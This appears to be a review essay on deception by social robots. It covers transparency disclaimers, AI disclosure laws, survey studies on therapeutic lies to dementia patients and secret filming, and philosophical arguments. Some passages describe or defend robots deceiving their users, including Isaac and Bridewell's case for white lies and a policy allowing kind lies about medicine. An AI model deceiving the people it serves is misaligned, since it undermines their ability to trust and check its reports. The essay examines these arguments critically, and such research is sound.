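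In a 2026 paper, Fischer and Jelínek work towards a systematic model of how "transparency utterances" help to calibrate people's trust in social robots. These are statements a robot makes about itself, such as how it works or what it can't do. Calibrating trust means bringing it into line with how reliable the robot is, so a good utterance might raise one user's trust and lower another's. Calibration is a better standard for a disclaimer than whether it makes people more sceptical. If the woman's robot is wrong once in 200 mornings, a disclaimer that makes her go to the kitchen every day has left her worse off.

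### Robots that show when they are deceiving

Esposito and colleagues propose a different kind of warning, in which a robot shows signs of discomfort whenever it says something deceptive. Their planned experiment uses Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden row of coloured pegs. In two versions, a Furhat robot would praise a student's guesses whether or not they were good, calmly in one and with signs of discomfort in the other. To show discomfort, it would widen its eyes as if in fear, blink 50% more often, stumble over words, pause for up to half a second, and raise its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on parts of the false praise (about a semitone for a voice at 200 hertz). In a third version, it would give only accurate feedback.

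The proposal, which reports no data, predicts that students will find the uncomfortable robot more humanlike and more transparent than the calm one. It also predicts that they will trust the uncomfortable robot more than the calm one but less than the accurate one.

Signals of discomfort, such as a stammer, are in principle specific warnings because they accompany particular statements. But the robot can show discomfort only over statements its designers have marked as deceptive, so it would state an honest error based on a wrong log in a calm voice. A user who had learned to listen for the stammer would then be more confident in the error than before. A maker who wants to deceive customers for profit can also leave the signals out. Esposito and colleagues have kinder deceptions in mind, such as encouraging a patient, and a maker might be willing to include the signals for those.

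The third weakness is that people may misread the signals. Esposito and colleagues acknowledge that individual cues predict human deception poorly. They cite work by Levine in which only higher pitch and wider pupils stood out as reliable, and even these effects shrank over time. Designers could make a robot's cues perfectly regular, but users would still have to learn what the cues mean, and they might mistake a stammer for a faulty loudspeaker. The planned experiment begins with a neutral conversation so that students can learn how the robot normally behaves.

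There is also some tension between encouraging the student and being transparent with him. If he notices the discomfort and understands it, the praise will no longer encourage him, and if he doesn't, the robot has not been transparent. Esposito and colleagues write of "subconscious signals", which suggests that they hope for something in between. The game offers a good way to test this, because the robot also places small pegs that show truthfully how close each guess was. Researchers could measure checking directly by recording whether students look at these pegs more carefully after uncomfortable praise than after calm praise.

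### "Someone else controls what I say"

Of the three notices, only a control disclosure contradicts the no-lie assumption, and it is the least studied. The closest evidence comes from the medication video by Wang and colleagues. Mentioning the family's shared account made people much more likely to suspect that somebody had altered the robot's information, but not significantly less likely to follow that information.

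However, the robot in the video offered the change of schedule as a reason to believe it, not as a warning, and a family member who updates a schedule is usually doing what the family wants. A real control disclosure would name someone whose interests might differ from the user's. For example, the daughter needs to know "Your care agency can correct this log" if she is relying on the log as evidence of when the agency's carer arrived. In the shop, "The manufacturer wrote this description" would show customers that they should judge the robot's claim about the battery as they would the manufacturer's own brochure.

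Research on warranting suggests that people would take into account a disclosure that the maker controls what a robot says, as they do when they discount good reviews on a business's own website. But someone who has lived with a robot for a year may hear "My maker chose my words" as a quaint remark about the robot's origins. The disclosure would probably be more effective if the robot gave it with claims in which the maker has a stake, such as a recommendation of the premium plan, but not with weather forecasts.

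### What the law requires

In three laws, lawmakers have chosen a notice that tells people they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required this notice since August 2026 from providers of AI systems that interact directly with people. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026, and New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025.

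| Law | Who must receive an identity disclosure | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious that it is one | At the first interaction at the latest |
| California | Users whom the chatbot could mislead into thinking it is human, and all users known to be minors | For minors, also every three hours during long conversations |
| New York | All users of an AI companion | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and every three hours during long ones |

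None of these laws is limited to software on a screen. The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, including ones that affect physical surroundings. This definition covers a robot with a language model. It may not cover a robot that only plays recordings when fixed conditions apply, because the Act is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people.

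California's definition covers AI systems that converse in natural language, respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It exempts voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to stir emotions. The law wouldn't need this exemption if it didn't cover devices, so a tabletop companion like ElliQ plausibly counts. New York's definition requires a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A companion robot could easily do all three, while a robot that guides customers around a shop would not.

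The European and Californian duties may have little effect on most physical robots, because they make an exception for obvious cases. A reasonably observant person can see that Pepper or a talking lamp is a machine. The exception is less clear-cut for people with dementia. Under the AI Act's introductory text, providers should take account of users who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them, so the maker of a doll for dementia patients would be unwise to rely on the exception. New York makes no exception for obvious cases. A companion robot there has to tell its user, aloud or in writing, that she is not communicating with a human, even if she has owned it for a year.

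All three provisions require an identity disclosure. None makes a robot warn the woman that its log may be wrong, or tell her that the care agency can edit it. California also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors, but that warning is about the product as a whole. Article 50 has providers mark synthetic speech so that software can detect it, but that doesn't help someone listening in her kitchen. Ordinary consumer law forbids companies to mislead customers and might cover a false claim about fall detection, but it is generally enforced after customers have been misled.

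The choice makes sense for the problem lawmakers had in mind, which was people mistaking chatbots for humans or growing too attached to them. It fits the pill case badly because the woman already knows that her robot is a machine. If she also believes that machines don't lie, the one sentence New York requires may remind her every morning of her reason not to check what the robot tells her.

The disclaimer can also become false during the day. Suppose the robot tells her at breakfast that she is not talking to a human. At ten the software freezes, and a remote carer takes over the robot's voice and tells her that she took her tablet at eight. None of the three provisions requires the robot to announce that a person is now speaking.

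## Which deceptions by robots are considered acceptable

The disclosure laws require some robots to say what they are, but they leave open whether a robot may lie to users for their own good. Suppose the woman with the care robot is a widow who has begun to forget that her husband is dead. If she asks the robot when he will be home, many people would want it to lie. The same people would probably object if it lied about her pills or filmed her without telling her.

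### Maria, Alex and Anita

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Andres Rosero and colleagues tested reactions to robot deception with three stories, each matching one of Danaher's three types. They recruited people online and analysed the answers of 498, each of whom had read one story. Some readers mentioned the robot's programming.

In the story about external state deception, a robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband Steven will be home, and the robot says he will be home soon, although it knows that he died about three years ago. In the story about hidden state deception, Alex stays in a rented holiday home with a cleaning robot. Nothing suggests that it can do anything but clean, but it records video as it works, including while Alex is there. In the story about superficial state deception, a robot in a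 home goods shop helps a worker called Anita carry a couch. It says "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow", although it has no feelings. Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks a colleague to help her.

Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said how they would justify what the robot did and whether anyone else had been deceptive.

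| | Lie to Maria | Secret filming | Feigned soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Readers who called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Readers who said that nothing justified it | 6% | 36% | 23% |
| Readers who said that nobody else was deceptive | 78% | 20% | 74% |

(The percentages follow the published counts.)

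Readers found the lie and the feigned soreness about equally deceptive, yet their approval differed by 62 points. So people's disapproval of a robot doesn't depend only on how deceptive they think it is. Readers also disagreed with each other about the lie. Its approval ratings had a standard deviation of 59 points, so a good many readers must have disapproved of it.

The justifications suggest why readers accepted some deceptions more than others. For the lie, 64 readers said it prevented harm and 34 said it spared Maria's feelings. For the feigned soreness, 44 said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. For the filming, which was harder to defend, 23 mentioned safety (the story includes a string of robberies nearby) and 15 thought the owner might be checking the quality of the cleaning. But everyone was asked for a justification, so some readers may have offered one they didn't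 find convincing.

Readers mostly blamed a person for the robot's deception when the story had an obvious culprit. In the filming story, 111 of 161 blamed the owner or manager of the house. Most of the 169 who read about Maria seem to have attributed the lie to the robot itself. Only 36 named a programmer or developer, although someone must have decided to let her robot lie.

Each type of deception had only one story, so nobody can tell whether readers were reacting to the type or to the story. In Maria's story, the truth could bring back painful memories, she will ask again if the robot ignores her, and the robot can't consult her doctor every time. The other two stories give the robot no such reasons for deceiving people. The study could instead have used a shop robot that falsely tells a customer a sofa is the last in stock, a care robot that doesn't mention it can detect a fall through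 the bathroom door, and a toy robot that tells a frightened child it is scared of the dark too. The lie about the sofa is an external state deception, like the lie to Maria, but readers might well find it the least acceptable of these three.

Some people may also have rated something other than the deception. When Rosero and colleagues asked participants which behaviour they had judged, between 60% and 72% of each group clearly named the intended one.

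### When the deception concerns pills

In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 100 ordinary adults about two situations. In one, an older adult is learning to sort pills, and deception might keep them from giving up. In the other, a child is playing Connect Four, and the opponent could play badly on purpose or let the child cheat.

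When the adult and the child had each made one mistake and were frustrated, respondents' answers about the two situations did not differ significantly (p = .055). When the adult had sorted half of the pills incorrectly and the child had lost five games in a row, respondents were clearly less willing to accept deceiving the adult than the child. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because badly sorted pills can do serious harm.

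They also had 22 ethics experts apply formal theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, to the same situations. In the case with many mistakes, four of the five theories led to the same difference. The exception was social justice theory, but with so few experts the study could easily have missed a real difference. The two situations also differ in more than risk, since people may think that letting a child win is a normal part of playing with children. Still, the respondents who resisted deceiving the adult did so when the adult most needed accurate feedback.

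### Lies in dementia care

Maria's robot only did what many human carers do. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) describes how the advice to carers changes as dementia progresses. In the early stages, carers should keep the person in touch with reality, for instance by mentioning the date, the weather and the names of relatives. Later, such reminders can cause distress, and some carers turn to *therapeutic lying*, which means lying for the benefit of the person in their care. If someone asks where their dead mother is, the carer might answer that she will come tomorrow. Carers also use such lies to get people to take their medicine.

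It isn't always clear who a lie benefits. In a study of Norwegian nursing homes that Cox and colleagues recount, Christine Øye and Frode Jacobsen counted white lies as one of five kinds of "informal restraint". The others were distraction, pressure, offers and threats, such as threatening to send a resident back to their room. Some of these practices stem from staff shortages. A carer with nine other residents to wash may lie because there is no time for a long conversation. A robot can answer the same question repeatedly without falling behind, so lack of time is a weaker justification for having it lie.

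The robot could also give an answer between the truth and a lie. When Maria asks about Steven, it might say "Tell me about him", which responds to her interest in him without saying anything false. According to *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser ranks such options, starting with distraction and redirection and leaving outright lies as a last resort. Maria's story didn't offer readers this middle option, so some of those who approved of the lie may only have preferred it to telling her that her husband was dead.

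A robot that told therapeutic lies would have to judge how far a person's dementia had progressed and whether she could cope with the truth that day. It would also need more than one lie, because the same lie works less well each time. Cox and colleagues leave open whether people would accept a robot that made up its own lies. A language model could easily make them up, but nobody would have approved them first.

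Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia interacted with physical robots. Most of the potential deception concerned what the robot was, and much of it came from the people who presented the robot. Of the seven studies that described how staff introduced the robot, staff said clearly that it was a robot in four, left the question open in two, and treated it like a human baby in one. Of the thirteen that reported what staff said during the sessions, staff explained the robot truthfully at some point in eight, but kept up the illusion in five, for example by telling a man that the robot seal Paro liked him. In one study, carers got people out of bed by saying that the robot cat was waiting for them. None of the studies reported explaining the illusion to participants afterwards.

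Many studies described people as calmer, more cheerful or less lonely with the robots, but only nine quantified these changes, and few of the changes were statistically significant. The illusion could also upset people. Some thought the robot cat was asking for something and became distressed because they couldn't provide it. One person who heard a baby robot cry said, "I can't breastfeed him."

It is often hard to tell whether a person with dementia is fooled by a robot or playing along. A patient who told Paro that he loved it also pointed out where its batteries were. Wang and colleagues argue that deception becomes a problem when people don't knowingly play along, and that the benefits must then greatly exceed the ethical risks. They advise staff to go along with a person's impression of the robot without adding to it. Most of the studies relied on carers and researchers to report what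 people with dementia thought, as did most research on whether lying to them is acceptable. Unlike Maria, the readers who approved of the lie to her knew that Steven was dead and did not have to wait for him.

### A robot that teases

Some deceptions are meant to amuse the person deceived. Turkish ice cream vendors are known for offering a customer a cone on a long rod and snatching it away several times before handing it over. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that does this with an imitation cone. It bounces the cone from side to side, twists it away from the approaching hand, swings it in arcs and finally waves it out of reach.

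The researchers recruited 91 people and analysed the answers of 90. Each person took the cone from the arm twice, once with the tricks and once without, in random order. Nobody had told them to expect deception. The table gives the effect of the tricks as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a rating that they explain once other known differences are set aside. By convention, .06 is a medium effect and .14 a large one.

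| Rating | Effect of the tricks | Size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptiveness | Higher | .52 |
| Pleasure | Higher | .45 |
| Engagement | Higher | .42 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | .06 |
| Robot's reliability | Lower | .50 |
| Robot's transparency | Lower | .36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | .27 |
| Robot's ethics | Lower | .15 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | .50 |

Participants enjoyed the tricks but trusted the robot less because of them. The questionnaire's measure of moral trust comprises transparency, benevolence and ethics. The length of the tricks made no significant difference.

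The arm's quick movements near people's hands, rather than its deception, may explain part of the fall in perceived safety. A third condition, in which the arm made equally fast flourishes but never pulled the cone away, would have separated the two effects. The experiment also had no human vendor for comparison, and a person who played the same tricks might have lost as much trust.

Unlike a false statement, this kind of deception also leaves the customer nothing to verify, because they see the cone swing away and the trick is over within a minute. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people who had lost some moral trust in the arm would then doubt what it told them, for example about whether the ice cream contained nuts. If they would, users might check a playful robot's claims more than a solemn one's.

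### Conditions for a permissible lie

Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, proposes conditions under which a robot may deceive a patient. Users tend to exaggerate what a robot can do, especially if it talks to older people or plays with children. If the robot falls far short of what they imagine, Matthias argues, one might accuse the manufacturer of deceiving them. To judge whether and why this is wrong, Matthias examines three things that deception can damage: trust, autonomy and people's confidence in communication. A deception that damages none of these may be permissible, and in some cases may even be the right thing to do.

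Cox and colleagues summarise the resulting conditions. The lie must be in the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent.

The lie to Maria does not clearly meet these conditions. It may be in her interests if the truth would make her grieve all over again, but it could lead to harm if she then spends the evening waiting at the window. It doesn't obviously increase her autonomy. She may choose better when she is calm, but she can't make sensible plans around a man who isn't coming. Transparency is the hardest condition to meet, because the lie would not comfort her if the robot told her that it was lying.

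These conditions could arguably be met if the robot is transparent to somebody, though not necessarily to Maria or at that moment. Her family could know what it will say, and she could have agreed to it while she was well. This is probably the best anyone can do, but it weakens the protection, because a daughter who is tired of the question about Steven has her own reasons to approve the lie.

Rosalind Abdool, who writes about human caregivers, would also require that there be no plausible alternative to deception. This condition is useful for robots too. Maria's robot would have to try saying "Tell me about him" first, and it could lie only if that failed.

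### The case for robots that can tell white lies

Isaac and Bridewell's 2017 essay, *White Lies on Silver Tongues*, goes beyond permitting deception and argues that robots need to be able to deceive. As Danaher explains their reasoning, every conversation has standing norms, which are shared expectations about its purpose, and in most conversations these include telling the truth. A speaker who deceives violates these norms for an ulterior motive, but the motive can be better than the norm it overrides. Danaher gives the example of someone who heroically lies to the Nazi authorities about the Jews in the basement. People also rely on flattery and tact to get along. A robot must therefore be able to put some goals above the truth if it is to behave ethically and fit into human society.

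One of Isaac and Bridewell's examples is a problem for this argument. A friend asks what you thought of his poem, and you reply, "You must have put a lot of work into it." They say this evasion stays within the expected standards of conversation. But if it violates no norm, then by their definition it isn't deception, and a robot could be just as tactful without being able to deceive anyone.

In the case of the Nazi authorities, the person deceived is a dangerous outsider. The case supports letting a robot lie to a burglar about whether its owner is at home, but it doesn't show that the robot should lie to its owner.

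White lies to the user need a separate defence, since even harmless ones make the speaker a less reliable source. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (Sætra, 2021) gives the example of a partner who always says that your outfit looks good. You may trust your partner as much as ever, but you can no longer rely on their opinion of your outfits. Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer, whom Sætra cites, found that lies told for another person's benefit can increase trust in some games. They distinguish trust in someone's goodwill from trust in their honesty. A robot's white lies could plausibly increase a user's trust in its goodwill while reducing trust in its honesty, and only trust in its honesty helps the user decide whether to look in the pill box.

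A robot that can work out which falsehood will calm Maria can probably also work out which one will persuade her to buy a subscription. Isaac and Bridewell would rightly call the second use unethical, but the maker decides which goal the robot serves.

### Why a hidden camera might be a betrayal

Danaher is relaxed about a robot's feigned feelings, and thinks that lies about the outside world should follow the same rules for robots as for people. He considers hidden state deception the gravest type. His argument uses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between *thin* relations, such as a purchase, and *thick* ones, such as friendship:

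1. Thick relations carry duties of loyalty that thin ones don't.
2. Betrayal is whatever gives a person good reason to rethink what a thick relation meant. Typically, a third party is involved.
3. A companion robot can have a thick relation with its user. Companies sell such robots as friends and carers, and a robot that is part of someone's life for years can come to share a history with her.
4. If the robot secretly records her for a company, she has good reason to rethink that relation.
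5. Hidden state deception by such a robot is therefore a betrayal, and an appeal to some wider benefit can't easily excuse it.

Many people will reject the third premise. Margalit himself suggests at one point that thick relations exist only between humans. Danaher returns to his argument about behaviour as evidence, which holds that a robot can be a friend if it consistently behaves like one. He finds it ironic that critics who call all robot affection fake can't explain what is especially bad about a robot that spies on its owner.

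But the critics can explain why spying on someone through a friendly robot wrongs her more than hiding a camera in a lamp. The company uses a friendly face to win her confidence, then uses that confidence to spy on her. This is worse even if the robot was never her friend. Danaher also mentions an approach that doesn't depend on friendship: giving robots or their makers the duties of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. He objects that such duties currently cover few relationships. For care robots, extending them still seems easier than settling whether a doll can be a friend.

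Sætra makes a different objection, that the line between feigning one state and hiding another is unclear. A robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy, and one that strokes its chin before answering, as if puzzled, conceals that it could have answered at once. Danaher could reply that hiding a camera does more damage than hiding a lack of puzzlement. That is surely true, but then the camera is worse because of the damage, and the type of deception matters less.

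The low approval of secret filming agrees with Danaher's ranking, and Rosero and colleagues suggest that readers may have felt it was a betrayal. But Alex had only just met the cleaning robot, so there was hardly a close relationship to betray, and readers might have objected as strongly to a camera hidden in the smoke alarm.

They also mention a real case that involved no friendship. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that Roomba robot vacuums had photographed people at home during tests, including young children and people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures as training data, and some of the pictures leaked to social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people had consented through user agreements. If so, the company had disclosed the camera's use, but in agreements that people rarely read.

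### Harm to the user

Sharkey and Sharkey judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, regardless of intent. They would accept Paro comforting a patient who thinks it has feelings, as long as the illusion does no harm. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, by contrast, thinks an imaginary relationship with a robot is wrong in itself because people have a duty to see the world as it is.

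Deception by robots may cause two kinds of harm. People who think a robot cares about them may neglect their friends, tell it secrets that it passes on, or buy what it recommends. Their relatives may visit less because the robot seems to keep them company. The second kind comes from overestimating what a robot understands. People may trust a robot that seems to grasp a situation with a job it can't do, such as looking after a child. The robot might not be able to tell whether the child has picked up scissors for a craft project or to stick them in a toaster.

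Since makers can often foresee such mistakes, Sharkey and Sharkey put the burden of proof on them. Comparing robots to medicines, they propose banning any robot for babies, young children or vulnerable older people by default until its maker produces convincing evidence that it improves users' wellbeing.

The evidence that these deceptions cause harm is thin. Sharkey and Sharkey admit that their worries about children are partly speculative, because nobody could ethically leave babies with robots to find out. They rely instead on evidence from children in Romanian orphanages and monkeys raised with artificial mothers, but both groups were deprived of much more than honest companionship. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of a robot's emotional displays on older people in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*. Residents of two retirement villages had eight sessions over four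 weeks with a robot that either displayed emotions or didn't. The displays had no apparent effect on residents' attachment to the robot or acceptance of it, and attachment stayed between low and medium.

That result is only mildly reassuring, because Van Maris and colleagues analysed just 14 people, all in reasonable cognitive health, and the robot was there to teach them rather than keep them company. A drug regulator wouldn't accept such a small trial as proof of safety. This supports Sharkey and Sharkey's proposal, because a default ban would shift the disadvantage of missing evidence from users to makers.

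Trials can detect harm to the people who use a robot, but however large they are, they cannot detect a slow change in how everyone else treats what robots and people say.

### Harm to trust in general

Sætra is concerned that deception by social robots will gradually weaken a culture of trust. People cooperate because they start out trusting each other's words and signals. Social robots set off the same responses, for instance by making eye contact, and designers often gain by exploiting them. People who discover a deception trust less the next time, and Sætra expects their distrust to spread from robots to other people. Even if deceptions go undiscovered, people who respond little to social signals may gain an advantage much more slowly, because they are harder to exploit.

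The argument depends mostly on the step from distrusting robots to distrusting people, and Sætra calls for research on it. The closest evidence comes from the card game with the two lamp-like robots, after which players thought worse of robots in general, but this doesn't show that distrust spreads to people. People are also good at keeping distrust in one setting from affecting another. Sætra points out that in some markets sellers routinely overstate their prices, and buyers don't feel betrayed because they expect it. People could learn to treat a robot's compliments the same way and still trust each other.

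Some loss of trust might even be welcome. If the robot falsely tells the woman she took her pills at eight, and she learns to check her pill box now and then, her trust will better match the robot's reliability. But she would be worse off if she stopped believing its correct reminders or began to suspect the carer, who had never misled her.

### What the standards ask of designers

In 2010, a group of British experts drew up principles of robotics for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body. Under the fourth principle, which Sharkey and Sharkey quote, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and designers should make it clear that a robot is a machine.

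This principle is narrower than it sounds, because it doesn't specifically address false claims about the world, such as a wrong answer about a tablet. It clearly rules out a companion doll that pretends to be lonely so that its owner keeps paying. But Maria's robot may comply with it, because the lie about Steven doesn't exploit her or hide that the speaker is a machine.

The British standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, classes deception as an ethical hazard, whether or not anyone intended it, and says designers should assess and reduce the risk. This is close to Sharkey and Sharkey's focus on harm. However, designers weigh hazards against benefits, so the standard doesn't in itself forbid a therapeutic lie. Another standard, IEEE 7001, calls for autonomous systems to be transparent.

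Ethicists have also written principles for care robots. Santa Clara University's *older adults carebots and deceit* says makers should preserve older people's autonomy and rules out manipulation, but it only warns that deception may lead to feelings of betrayal and distrust. Like the standards, it leaves designers to decide the hard cases.

### What kind lies do to checking

If a robot may lie only to people who can't cope with the truth and can't retain it, it may lie only to the people least able to check what it says. Maria doesn't remember the funeral, and if she finds the death certificate, she may have forgotten it by dinner. Someone else has to check for her. The robot could record every lie it tells, with the reason, for her daughter and a nurse to read. According to warranting theory, this record would be most credible if the robot's maker couldn't edit it.

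Dementia symptoms also fluctuate. On a clear morning, Maria might remember that Steven is dead when the robot tells her he is on his way. She would know it had lied, and she might refuse the next tablet it offers her.

Allowing kind lies also affects users who don't need them. Suppose the maker lets the robot give a false answer about tablets when the truth would upset the user. One answer in a hundred is such a lie, and four more are wrong by mistake. (These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.) If the woman in the pill case knows about the policy, she can no longer assume that the robot never lies. Her doubt rises from 4% to 5%, and a look in the box is worth 4.5 units to her instead of 3.6. If avoiding the walk to the kitchen is worth 4 units to her, she now goes. If she doesn't know about the policy, she stays in her chair and accepts five false answers in a hundred instead of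 four. The maker can preserve her belief that the robot never lies only by keeping the policy from her.

The damage could be limited by allowing the robot to lie about Steven but never about medicine, money or visitors. Users would still have grounds for the no-lie assumption where it matters most, and the answers about pill sorting suggest that many people would favour this restriction. But it is hard to confine a lie to one subject. If Maria won't take her tablet until Steven gets home, a robot that has promised his return must either lie again to get her to take it or admit that he isn't coming.

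The maker could instead allow the robot to lie only to users who have a diagnosis and whose consent is on record. A healthy user could then infer that the robot isn't allowed to lie to her. Someone in the early stages of dementia couldn't be so sure, and asking the robot whether it would ever lie to her wouldn't help. A robot that isn't allowed to lie will truthfully say no, but one that is allowed to may also say no, because the truth would frighten her. Her daughter, who has seen the settings, would be a more reliable source.
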